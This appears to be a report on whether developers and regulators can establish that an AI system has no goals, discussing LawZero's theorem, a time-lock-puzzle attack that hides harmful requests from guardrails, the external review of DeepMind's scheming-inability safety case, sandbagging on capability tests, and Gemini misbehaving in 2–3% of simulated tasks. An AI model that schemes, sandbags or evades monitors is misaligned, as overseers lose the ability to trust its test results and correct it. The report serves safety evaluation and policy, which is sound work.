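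Trained networks show the combined effect of *R*_shell and *C*_bad, so researchers couldn't tell from a bad result which premise had failed. To measure *R*_shell alone, they would need networks with random weights and low loss, which are very rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest using physicists' methods for estimating how common rare states are, or exploring each band by training with added random noise.

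For *C*_bad, they suggest comparing networks with the same loss and checking whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of its updates, predicts which networks are dangerous. If something does, training might accidentally favour those networks. Researchers could use a harmless stand-in for danger, such as consistently underestimating the chance of rain.

The paper leaves these experiments to future work. Small artificial worlds would be a good place to start, because researchers could calculate the exact posterior and see which predictors deviate from it. Even a good result would not show whether large networks trained on human language behave the same way.

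### Objections from other researchers

The published objections discussed here address LawZero's 2025 proposals, which predate Theorem 5.26. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that no guardrail outside a model can reliably make it safe. Its main result uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter with much less computing time can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

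They prove a similar result for filters that check a model's outputs. For any language model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

Ball and colleagues apply these results to the plan to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for a more powerful agent. They also ask why anyone would keep the untrusted agent if the guardrail had to be just as intelligent. A cautious guardrail could refuse every prompt it can't assess, but it would then also refuse harmless prompts that look the same as harmful ones.

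These proofs show that no such filter works for every possible model, and Ball and colleagues agree that the model in their main proof is contrived. A filter might still work well on the models people build. The results provide little evidence about claim (c), because a predictor could have no goals and still fail as a guardrail. They matter more for claim (b) and for the assumption that the guardrail keeps the total risk low.

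*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier result from Bengio's group, a mathematical limit on harm, for assuming that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. It argues that verifying this would require already knowing that the system understands the world well enough to be safe. The July paper makes the same assumption in its argument for accuracy, and defends it by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The proof of Theorem 5.26 doesn't need the assumption. But the posterior determines which predictors the theorem counts as dangerous, so the theorem would be much less useful if the posterior were badly wrong about the world.

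The note also objects that no theorem about training can enforce a promise not to add a scaffold, which is a matter of governance. This is a good reason to limit LawZero's claim to the predictor.

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that a system can't learn cause and effect without acting on the world. A commenter replied that human writing contains much causal knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to search for information and use tools, as long as the predictor isn't rewarded for the effects of doing so. This objection is mainly about how useful a Scientist AI would be. The post's other concern, that training on human text reintroduces characters with human goals, bears directly on claim (c). Labelling the data is meant to prevent this, and only experiments on a trained predictor can show how well it works.

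### Models trained by imitation and reinforcement learning

The health agency's forecaster is a language model, so it probably learned first to imitate human text and then to give answers that people liked. LawZero's argument doesn't cover a model trained this way. The table applies the argument's requirements to five common ways of training or selecting a forecaster.

| Training or selection method | Can an answer's effects change the reward? | Does the argument apply? |
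|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word of existing text | No | No, because the model learns to imitate people |
| Reward answers that reviewers like | Yes, through the reviewers' reactions | No |
| Reward completed tasks in the outside world | Yes | No |
| Score forecasts of past flu seasons | No | Only if the other requirements hold too |
| Keep the version that did best in use | Yes | No |

Training a model without rewarding it for the consequences of its outputs isn't enough to show that it has no goals. When a model learns to predict existing text, its outputs can't change that text, but it may still learn to act like the people who wrote it. LawZero's argument also depends on the labelled data and on using the posterior as the training target.

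Scoring forecasts of past seasons comes closest to what LawZero has in mind, since no forecast can change last winter's admissions. If the developer gave an ordinary language model only this kind of further training, the training would not encourage a preference for renewal, but it might not remove one the model already had. As long as accurate forecasts also served that preference, the training scores would look the same with or without it.

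Bengio and colleagues specify that the Scientist AI should not start from an existing language model, because their guarantees rely on training with enough labelled data for the predictor to learn what statements mean. They suggest that retraining an existing model with their method could still show whether the method makes models more honest or accurate. This would be much cheaper than training a predictor from scratch, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply to the resulting model.

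LawZero also intends to build agents from its predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent could use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose its actions accordingly. He hopes that similar mathematics will show that such an agent is safe. The developer would have to defend the goals it gave the agent, because it could no longer claim that the deployed system had none.

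## How did a published claim of missing dangerous abilities stand up to outside review?

LawZero's argument about its predictor is largely theoretical, and no outside team seems to have reviewed a safety case for a deployed system that supposedly has no goals. The nearest reviewed precedent is a safety case that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model. They argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend, but they did not argue that it had no such goals.

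Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind claimed that a model lacked the ability to scheme, much as the developer of a non-agentic system would claim that it lacked agency. DeepMind's main evidence was how the model behaved in tests.

### Why DeepMind thought Gemini could not scheme

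DeepMind's argument has two steps.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. If a model needs both, the developer only has to show that one is missing. To argue that a model does need both, DeepMind used published literature and its own analysis of how a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. It then used tests to argue that one was missing.

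Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved two of five stealth tests and two of eleven situational-awareness tests. In the stealth tests, the model had to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. Many of the situational-awareness tests checked whether it would notice and remove restrictions on what it could do. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, at which, without extra safeguards, the company could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

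On eight of the situational-awareness tests, the model failed all 50 trials. By the 3/*n* rule, each result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. That could matter if a deployed model had thousands of opportunities and needed to succeed only once.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. By contrast, Anthropic (2025) asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and published the review with the report.

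Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. The method requires resolving every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counteract a developer's tendency to look for confirmation.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed doubts. Two of them then each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also traced possible routes to severe harm, checked whether the cited literature supported the claims, and wrote arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

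Many of the problems were apparent once the reviewers pooled their notes from the first reading. They say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent some of the four person-months reconstructing what DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system.

### What the failed tests showed

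The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The same likelihood ratio limits what anyone can prove from a log of ordinary forecasts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without some ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model that can do the test's tasks fails 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.75 times as likely if the model can't do the tasks as if it can. But a model whose ability would matter in deployment might still fail the test 70% of the time, because it plans badly, lacks the right tools or is holding back. A failure is then only about 1.4 times as likely if the model lacks the ability in deployment as if it has it. An assessor who started at 50% for both claims would finish at 83% for the narrow claim that the model can't do the tasks, and 58% for the broader claim that it lacks the ability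 in deployment.

Barrett and colleagues used verbal ratings instead of numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
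| Gemini fails the situational-awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The reviewers found that the tests were a poor basis for concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous abilities in deployment, but they did not find that it had them. The tests still provide weak support for the claim.

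The ratings were low partly because the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked essentially the same skill, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test multiplied the odds that the claim was true by 1.5 (another invented figure), eleven would multiply them by about 86, but three by only 3.4. The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it.

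DeepMind also offered no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. This gap matters because a model would need some situational awareness to fail a situational-awareness test on purpose. Failing could therefore mean that it lacked the ability or that it was hiding it. Proof is hard to get, as Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game showed, but DeepMind could at least have tried the retraining check that the auditors in that game used. The reviewers found that it had applied no technique of this kind.

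### Which system was the claim about?

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "AI model" in the top-level claim meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

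They then modelled a typical deployment as eleven components, including the people who assign and review the work, and said that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. That seems slightly overstated, because by their own account the language model ran as an agent with computer access during the situational-awareness tests. But most of those tests were single sessions, so they couldn't show what the model might learn from memory over weeks of work.

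The boundary matters because a deployment can supply an ability that the model lacks. A prompt may contain details about the company that the model could not have inferred. A scaffold may also combine steps that each look harmless, so that the sequence gets past the monitors without much stealth by the model.

### Severe harm without stealth

The first step in DeepMind's argument is the premise that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. DeepMind concluded that an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to succeed. The reviewers found no case studies or detailed threat modelling to support the premise, and offered two counterexamples.

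On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, this cost the UK economy alone up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change passed the company's ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

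CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning was about deliberate scheming, but they still count against the premise about oversight. If an honest mistake can pass the checks and cause this much damage, a saboteur might only need to make a change that looks like an honest mistake.

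### Three arguments against the conclusion

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion, rather than arguments that the harm will happen.

The first counter-case is that the tests can't support DeepMind's claim. Besides the overlap and the possibility of sandbagging, the reviewers point out that the tests recorded actions, while the claim was about abilities inside the model. They also apply Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion that behavioural testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates needed for such serious harms.

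Their next argument is about human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work or who could shut it down. AI systems work faster than people, produce more than anyone can read, and may all fail together. Human reviewers get tired of alerts and learn to trust output that is usually right. If AI systems help write the code that monitors them, the oversight is no longer independent.

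The remaining counter-case is that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. A later version may differ from the one that passed, the testing software may be faulty or compromised, commercial pressure may override safety decisions, and staff may lack the training to notice problems. Feakins and colleagues see a similar gap in the wider literature. They criticise an influential paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, when they could matter more as systems become more capable.

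### DeepMind's side

DeepMind had already disclosed many of these weaknesses. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten as identified by DeepMind itself. DeepMind had acknowledged, for example, that the model might have been sandbagging, that companies have economic reasons to weaken oversight, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk from these defeaters nor explained why it was acceptable.

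DeepMind also released its tests publicly, which Barrett and colleagues commend. The Future of Life Institute noted the release too in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), and pointed out that the tests cover a model's capabilities but not its tendencies.

The safety case may have been a research exercise, in which case some of the criticism is less damaging. A paper that demonstrates a method doesn't need to name the teams that will use the model. Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but acknowledged that they didn't know whether DeepMind had used it for one. They also said the gaps reflect the state of the field.

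The evidence is mixed. The model card cites the safety case and concludes from tests in all four of its risk areas that the model is unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. But the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the critical levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the argument about stealth and situational awareness, but called the approach nascent and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

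DeepMind seems not to have published a response to the review, but it has changed its safety policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published six days before the review's date, adds a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind also says it is deploying safeguards that monitor the reasoning and actions of Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship model, and stop the model when necessary. These safeguards could reduce the risk even if the model were able to scheme.

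### Which findings apply to a claim of no goals?

The problem with the system boundary applies directly, and is probably worse, because a scaffold can give a system a goal as well as an ability. It mainly affects claim (b), that the deployed system shows no goal-directed behaviour within a named envelope. It affects claim (a), about present use, less because the health agency has only one configuration to describe.

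The finding about overlapping tests also applies to (b). If 400 runs of the flu forecaster all involve a threat to its contract, the agency may learn a lot about whether the forecaster has a goal of keeping the contract and almost nothing about its other possible goals. A reviewer would want to know how many different goals the tests could have revealed, and would give little weight to the number of runs.

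The demand for evidence about the organisation matters especially for claim (c), that the model has no latent goals. An argument from training depends on records of what the developer rewarded, which versions it discarded and why. If an engineer picked the final forecaster because customers liked it best, the training records might reveal that even if tests of the finished model didn't.

The CrowdStrike example also applies, though it challenges a different step. The faulty update caused harm without having goals, so a safety case built on the absence of goals either has to restrict its top-level claim to harm caused by goal-seeking or needs a separate argument about mistakes.

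The criticism of human oversight mostly doesn't apply to claim (c). DeepMind needed oversight to work because its argument allowed for a model with bad goals. A model with no goals of its own would still have none if nobody were watching it. Oversight does matter for claim (b) if the agency relies on staff to keep unapproved tools or instructions out of the system.

An inability claim is also easier to monitor than a claim that a system has no goals. Abilities tend to grow with successive models, so DeepMind can set an alert threshold well below the critical level and test regularly. On its situational-awareness tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two out of eleven and Gemini 3 Pro scored three. Nobody has a comparable scale for latent goals, and a forecaster that seems to have none might acquire one in a single round of retraining.

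DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", so it did not need to address what the model was inclined to do. A claim that a model has no goals must address this. DeepMind's 2026 framework now allows a similar argument about a model's inclinations. If a model reaches the new capability level, DeepMind may still accept the misalignment risk if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. That is narrower than a claim of no goals, because a model could have harmless goals, but it needs much of the same evidence.

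*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved about 2–3% of the time in simulated tasks, and up to 8% when the automated tester was trying to provoke them. The models sometimes recognised the tests, which typically made them behave more safely, so the rate in real use could be higher. The models were acting as agents on assigned tasks, so the results are weak evidence about whether a predictor would have goals of its own. But a developer who claimed that a system never showed goal-directed behaviour within its envelope could not dismiss a 2% rate as noise.

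## Which standard could developers and regulators meet?

Before it renews the forecaster's contract, the health agency has to decide whether to accept deployment-fit evidence from the log or require expanded-affordance tests. A regulator writing rules for many developers has the same choice, but also has to consider which of the two standards developers could cheat on.

### Comparing the two standards

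| | Deployment-fit evidence | Expanded-affordance tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low if a log exists, though somebody has to check the answers | High, with simulated officials, matched controls and many runs |
| Access needed | The log, the outcomes and the configuration | A copy of the model and its whole scaffold |
| Easiest way to game it | Choose a quiet year, or compare the rule with far-fetched goals | Train the model on the published tests |
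| Typical false alarm | A bug that happens to favour the developer | A goal that the testers supplied |
| Typical missed case | A goal that had no occasion to show itself | A goal in a system that recognises the test |
| What ends its validity | A new model, tool, user group or kind of question | A new model, or a change outside the tested envelope |

The logs of a forecaster that answers 40 questions a day take little effort to review, but an AI agent that works alone for hours produces far more to read. OpenAI uses automated monitors to review agents' activity, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate that they add 20% to the computing needed for the activity they monitor.

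The number of runs needed for expanded-affordance tests depends on how many combinations of tools the envelope allows. By the 3/*n* rule, testers need about 300 runs of each combination without a failure to conclude that its failure rate is below 1%. Ten permissions that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, which would require more than 300,000 runs.

Software testers reduce the number of runs in cases like this by choosing a few combinations that together contain every pair of settings. For ten permissions, six combinations are enough. One has everything off. Each permission is on in three of the other five, with a different three for each permission. Any two permissions are then both on at least once, because two sets of three chosen from five must overlap. These six combinations take 1,800 runs, and twelve combinations (3,600 runs) can cover every set of three. Testing so few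 combinations relies on the assumption that a goal needs no more than two or three permissions to become detectable and that no other setting hides it. The safety case should state this assumption.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If testers measure three outcomes in each of eight combinations and use the usual 5% significance level, a goal-free forecaster has about a 71% chance of failing at least one of the 24 comparisons, if they are independent. Testers can lower that chance to about 5% by using a level of 0.2% for each comparison. With the standard error of 0.007 from the contract-review test, the smallest shift that counts as significant then rises from 0.014 to about 0.022. An auditor who searches a log for many suspicious patterns has to make the same correction, and will also miss smaller distortions as a result.

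Gaming is easier to prevent with logs than with expanded-affordance tests. The agency holds the log, and an outside reviewer can choose the period and the list of rival goals before seeing any data. Expanded-affordance tests have to stay secret, which is difficult if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can read every question. The assessor should therefore keep some tests in reserve and treat the rest as public once they have run.

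Neither kind of evidence reliably reveals what the other misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, and then restored limited access. For the forecaster, testers could use the log in the same way, to decide which odd answers to investigate.

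### Matching the evidence to the claim

For claim (a), that the system shows no goal-directed behaviour in its present use, the appropriate evidence is the log plus interface controls, the settings that keep tools away from the forecaster and allow only the agency's analysts to use it. Without these controls, the agency can't be sure that next month's system will be the one that produced the log. In their advice on loss of control, Stix and colleagues also focus on things an organisation can restrict today, such as where a system runs, what it can reach and what it has authority to do, because researchers understand so little about what models are able and inclined to do.

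Claim (b), that the deployed system shows no goal-directed behaviour anywhere in a named envelope, also needs expanded-affordance tests across that envelope. The developer has to explain why the tests would have detected a goal, preferably by reporting how many planted goals they detected.

To support claim (c), that the model has no latent goals, the developer would need all of this, plus an argument from the model's design, records of what training rewarded, and evidence from the model's internals.

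An assessment that OpenAI announced in November 2026 will draw on nearly all these sources. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims about subversion, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not incentivise it, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion is narrower than goal-directedness, so a developer claiming that a model had no goals at all would have to prove more with the same evidence.

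Those 24 person-months are six times what the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took, but they may still not be enough. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, has called Apollo's access insufficient and expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

No published source seems to rank the three claims by how attainable they are, so this ranking is inferred from the evidence for each. Claim (a) is attainable now for a narrow system with a complete log and fixed permissions, as long as it concerns visible distortion and not the forecaster's reasons for being accurate. Claim (b) is partly attainable. It can be supported for a small envelope whose tools go only slightly beyond present use, because testers can still make a test look like ordinary work. For a wide envelope that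 includes email, money and long unattended runs, passing the tests is currently weak evidence.

Nobody can establish claim (c) for any current model, because LawZero's theorem depends on two unmeasured numbers, and a scan that finds no goals in a model's internals can't rule out one that researchers didn't think to look for.

### What laws and commitments require

No existing rule appears to require developers to show that a system has no goals, and none appears to treat non-agentic systems as a separate category. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the widely used definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers machines that infer how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The EU AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words. Under both definitions, the flu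 forecaster is as much an AI system as an agent that books flights.

Under the act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they do. Stix and colleagues note that the code lists loss of control as one of these risks. The code's safety and security chapter covers model evaluations, elicitation (how hard testers try to bring out what a model can do), propensities (what a model tends to do) and assessors from outside the company. A claim that a model has no goals is a claim about its propensities, so a developer could offer the evidence under that heading, but would still need to evaluate the model's capabilities.

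A bill by US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal does mention goals. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, which includes a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended". But the definition also includes operating beyond the intended scope and behaving unpredictably in ways that harm humanity, and a system without goals could do either.

State law has moved faster. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Its main novelty, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois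 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following New York's and California's definitions and thresholds.

Auditing compliance is different from auditing a safety case. SB 315 requires a developer to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor might confirm that the developer published the required documents on time without forming a view on whether the model pursued goals. The law may not help the health agency, because it applies to the largest developers of the most advanced models, and a small company could have built the forecaster.

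California passed two laws in September 2026 that require AI auditors to register and to include certain information in their reports. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws don't require any developer to have an audit. Their independence rules would suit an assessor of non-agency claims well. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who held material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

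There is still no comprehensive federal AI law. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September includes independent external audits but is voluntary and nonbinding. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could decide what a claim that a system has no goals must include, though nothing suggests that it intends to.

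### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's September guidelines come closest to requiring the kind of argument that a non-agentic claim needs. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must look for flaws in the case and write a dissent, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case. If a newly discovered problem could invalidate the case, the developer should activate a plan to pause the affected training.

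OpenAI is applying these guidelines itself, and nobody outside the company can enforce them. Its record gives some reason for caution. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that the company's April 2025 safety policy requested some evaluations but required none, and let the chief executive reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter, provided the company keeps to it.

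The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also don't cover deployment. In November, OpenAI said it also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage, it judges whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The forecaster's permissions would matter at the later stages.

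The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover a model trained purely by prediction. This is the closest any of these documents comes to treating non-agentic systems more lightly. The distinction depends on how the developer trained the model, which an auditor can check from records, rather than on the developer's claims about goals. But training method is only a rough guide to whether a system is agentic, since a model trained purely by prediction can still imitate people with goals or run inside a goal-seeking scaffold.

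A later proposal from OpenAI would have the opposite effect. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed an agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A pure predictor could cross such a threshold before any agent did, and it would then need safeguards no matter how strong the evidence that it had no goals. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

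### What would an assessor need?

An assessor of claim (a) needs the complete log, the later outcomes and a way to confirm the permissions, all of which the agency can supply. The log should be kept in storage that nobody can edit afterwards, a precaution OpenAI recommends for its own agents' records.

For claim (b), the assessor also needs a copy of the model and the exact scaffold, including prompts and filters. Testing the model through an ordinary chat window would miss a goal that comes from the scaffold. The assessor should be able to run tests that the developer hasn't seen, preferably on a machine that the developer can't monitor.

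Claim (c) requires the developer's private training records. The assessor would want to know which versions the developer discarded, whether customers' reactions influenced the choice, and what each stage of training rewarded. The assessor would also want to know whether training ever penalised the model for writing that it might be in a test, because its silence about tests would then be very weak evidence that it hadn't recognised them. OpenAI suggests tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which this blocks progress, and the assessor could ask for those figures.

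Kim and colleagues give a general reason to look at records as well as results. In their terms, an audit examines what a system does after deployment, while assurance also examines how people built it and continues throughout the system's life. They tried their assurance method on two real systems, including one that helps a public agency allocate housing. Claims (a) and (b) could rest mostly on outcomes, but claim (c) needs evidence about the process.

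Access like this is rare. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wants outside assessors to have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying the same question would have. After the Hugging Face incident, researchers from METR and another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

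OpenAI has since promised its four outside assessors some of its internal resources, including saved versions of models, source code and training data. How much they will get is in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in December that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that the assessors had the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae reports that neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

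Restricting the assessor to one stage of training would seriously weaken a claim that the system has no goals. Even if the assessor examined the reinforcement learning and found nothing that rewarded a goal, the model might have learned one from human text at an earlier stage.

According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic has offered METR "employee-like access", with exceptions such as model architectures (the models' internal designs). An assessor who can't see the architecture has to trust the developer about whether anything carries over from one question to the next.

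OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of a published assessment, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. A regulator that relied on such an assessment would need to see the unedited version.

### When does the assessor have to start again?

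A yearly audit works badly for a model that changes between audits. If the developer retrains the forecaster every April and the auditor reports every March on the version then in use, each report is out of date within weeks. Requiring a new audit when the model changes would work better, with a yearly review as a backstop.

The agency should require a new assessment whenever someone retrains or replaces the model, adds a tool, permission or memory, or changes the prompt or scaffold. It should also require one when the forecaster's circumstances change, for instance if the agency begins to publish the forecasts. Illinois's report on each "substantially modified" frontier model has a similar trigger, but the phrase leaves unclear whether switching on web search counts.

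Some changes require only part of the process. If testers have already covered web search as part of claim (b), the agency only has to confirm that the model and scaffold are still the ones they tested. It can check the model in minutes with a checksum. After retraining the model, the developer should repeat the behavioural tests.

### The case for a modest standard

Under a modest standard, regulators would accept claim (a) for most systems and require claim (b) only when a customer plans to add tools. The main advantage of this standard is that developers can meet it and inspectors can enforce it. For example, an inspector can read a list of permissions and check that the forecaster has no email account. Nobody can check that a model has no goals of any kind, so a law requiring claim (c) would in practice either prohibit the product or favor developers who confidently assert the claim in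 their paperwork without being able to show it.

The standard is also proportionate to the harm. Suppose a full assessment costs $600,000 and lowers the probability that a hidden goal causes serious harm from 4% to 2% (all three figures are invented). Judged by expected cost alone, the assessment is worth paying for if the harm would cost more than $30 million. The harm from a forecasting model whose worst answer wastes $1 million of antivirals is far below that threshold. If the same model ran a hospital's computer network, the assessment could easily be worth paying for.

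Customers may interpret a modest claim as a broad one. A developer who has shown that its forecaster behaved well for one winter may advertise it as a "non-agentic AI", and another customer may connect the forecaster to a bank account because of that label. Developers should therefore have to state the scope of the claim every time they use the term. This would not prevent every misunderstanding, but if a developer overstated the scope, a regulator could point to a specific false statement.

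The modest standard is weakest against a system that waits for an important occasion to pursue a goal, because such a system would pass. An agency that accepts claim (a) accepts that risk, but it can limit the damage by having a person review unusual forecasts.

### The case for a strict standard

Supporters of a strict standard would require something close to claim (c) before treating a system as non-agentic. Their best argument is that if a capable model did have a hidden goal, it might do far more damage than anything in its log, and the damage might be impossible to undo. A company that publishes its model's weights also cannot rely on an envelope.

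If agents need an assessment of 24 person-months and tools need only a log, developers will describe agents as tools to avoid the assessment. Customers will also turn tools into agents, because agents are more useful. As thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, "We can and will make it an agent." On this view, a claim about present use has little value, because commercial pressure will soon change the use.

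Relabelling is easier to deal with than severity. A regulator can check whether the deployed system includes code that acts on the model's outputs and feeds the results back. It can also treat every system as goal-directed until the developer shows otherwise, and refuse to relax any duty that depends on capability. Developers would then gain less from calling a system non-agentic. None of this helps with a goal in the model's weights, which inspecting the scaffold would not reveal.

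The argument from severity is sound for models that could cause a catastrophe, but demanding proof of claim (c) wouldn't make those models safer if nobody can supply it. A regulator could instead refuse to accept a safety case for such a model that depends on the claim that it has no goals. The developer would have to rely on containment, monitoring and limits on what the model can do, and could offer evidence about goals as additional support. The modest standard seems good enough for the flu forecaster. Neither standard currently justifies calling a highly capable model with published weights safe on the ground that it has no goals.

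### A sample claim for the forecaster

A developer could put claim (a) on a single page. All the details and results in this example are invented.

- Claim: version 3.2 of the forecaster, as the agency uses it, does not visibly distort its answers to bring about an outcome. The claim covers the deployed system in this use, and says nothing about the model in other software.
- Role in the safety case: the claim supports the objective that distorted forecasts will not cause serious waste of beds or antivirals. Separate evidence has to cover honest mistakes and misuse.
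- Envelope: the agency's 60 analysts type questions about next week's flu admissions, in weeks with between 150 and 600 admissions per region. The system has no tools and no memory, it returns one number, and the agency does not publish that number.
- Evidence from use: an auditor found no sign of goal-seeking in 10,000 logged answers from 52 weeks. Treating each week as one independent trial, fewer than about 6% of weeks should contain a distortion that the auditor would notice. Twelve answers given during contract reviews also looked normal.
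- Evidence from tests: an outside assessor sent 400 unseen questions through the usual web form, half of which mentioned a contract review. The average forecast differed by 0.002 between the two halves, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.012. The same test flagged all ten copies of the model that engineers had trained to shade their forecasts by 0.03, and five of ten copies that shaded them by 0.01.
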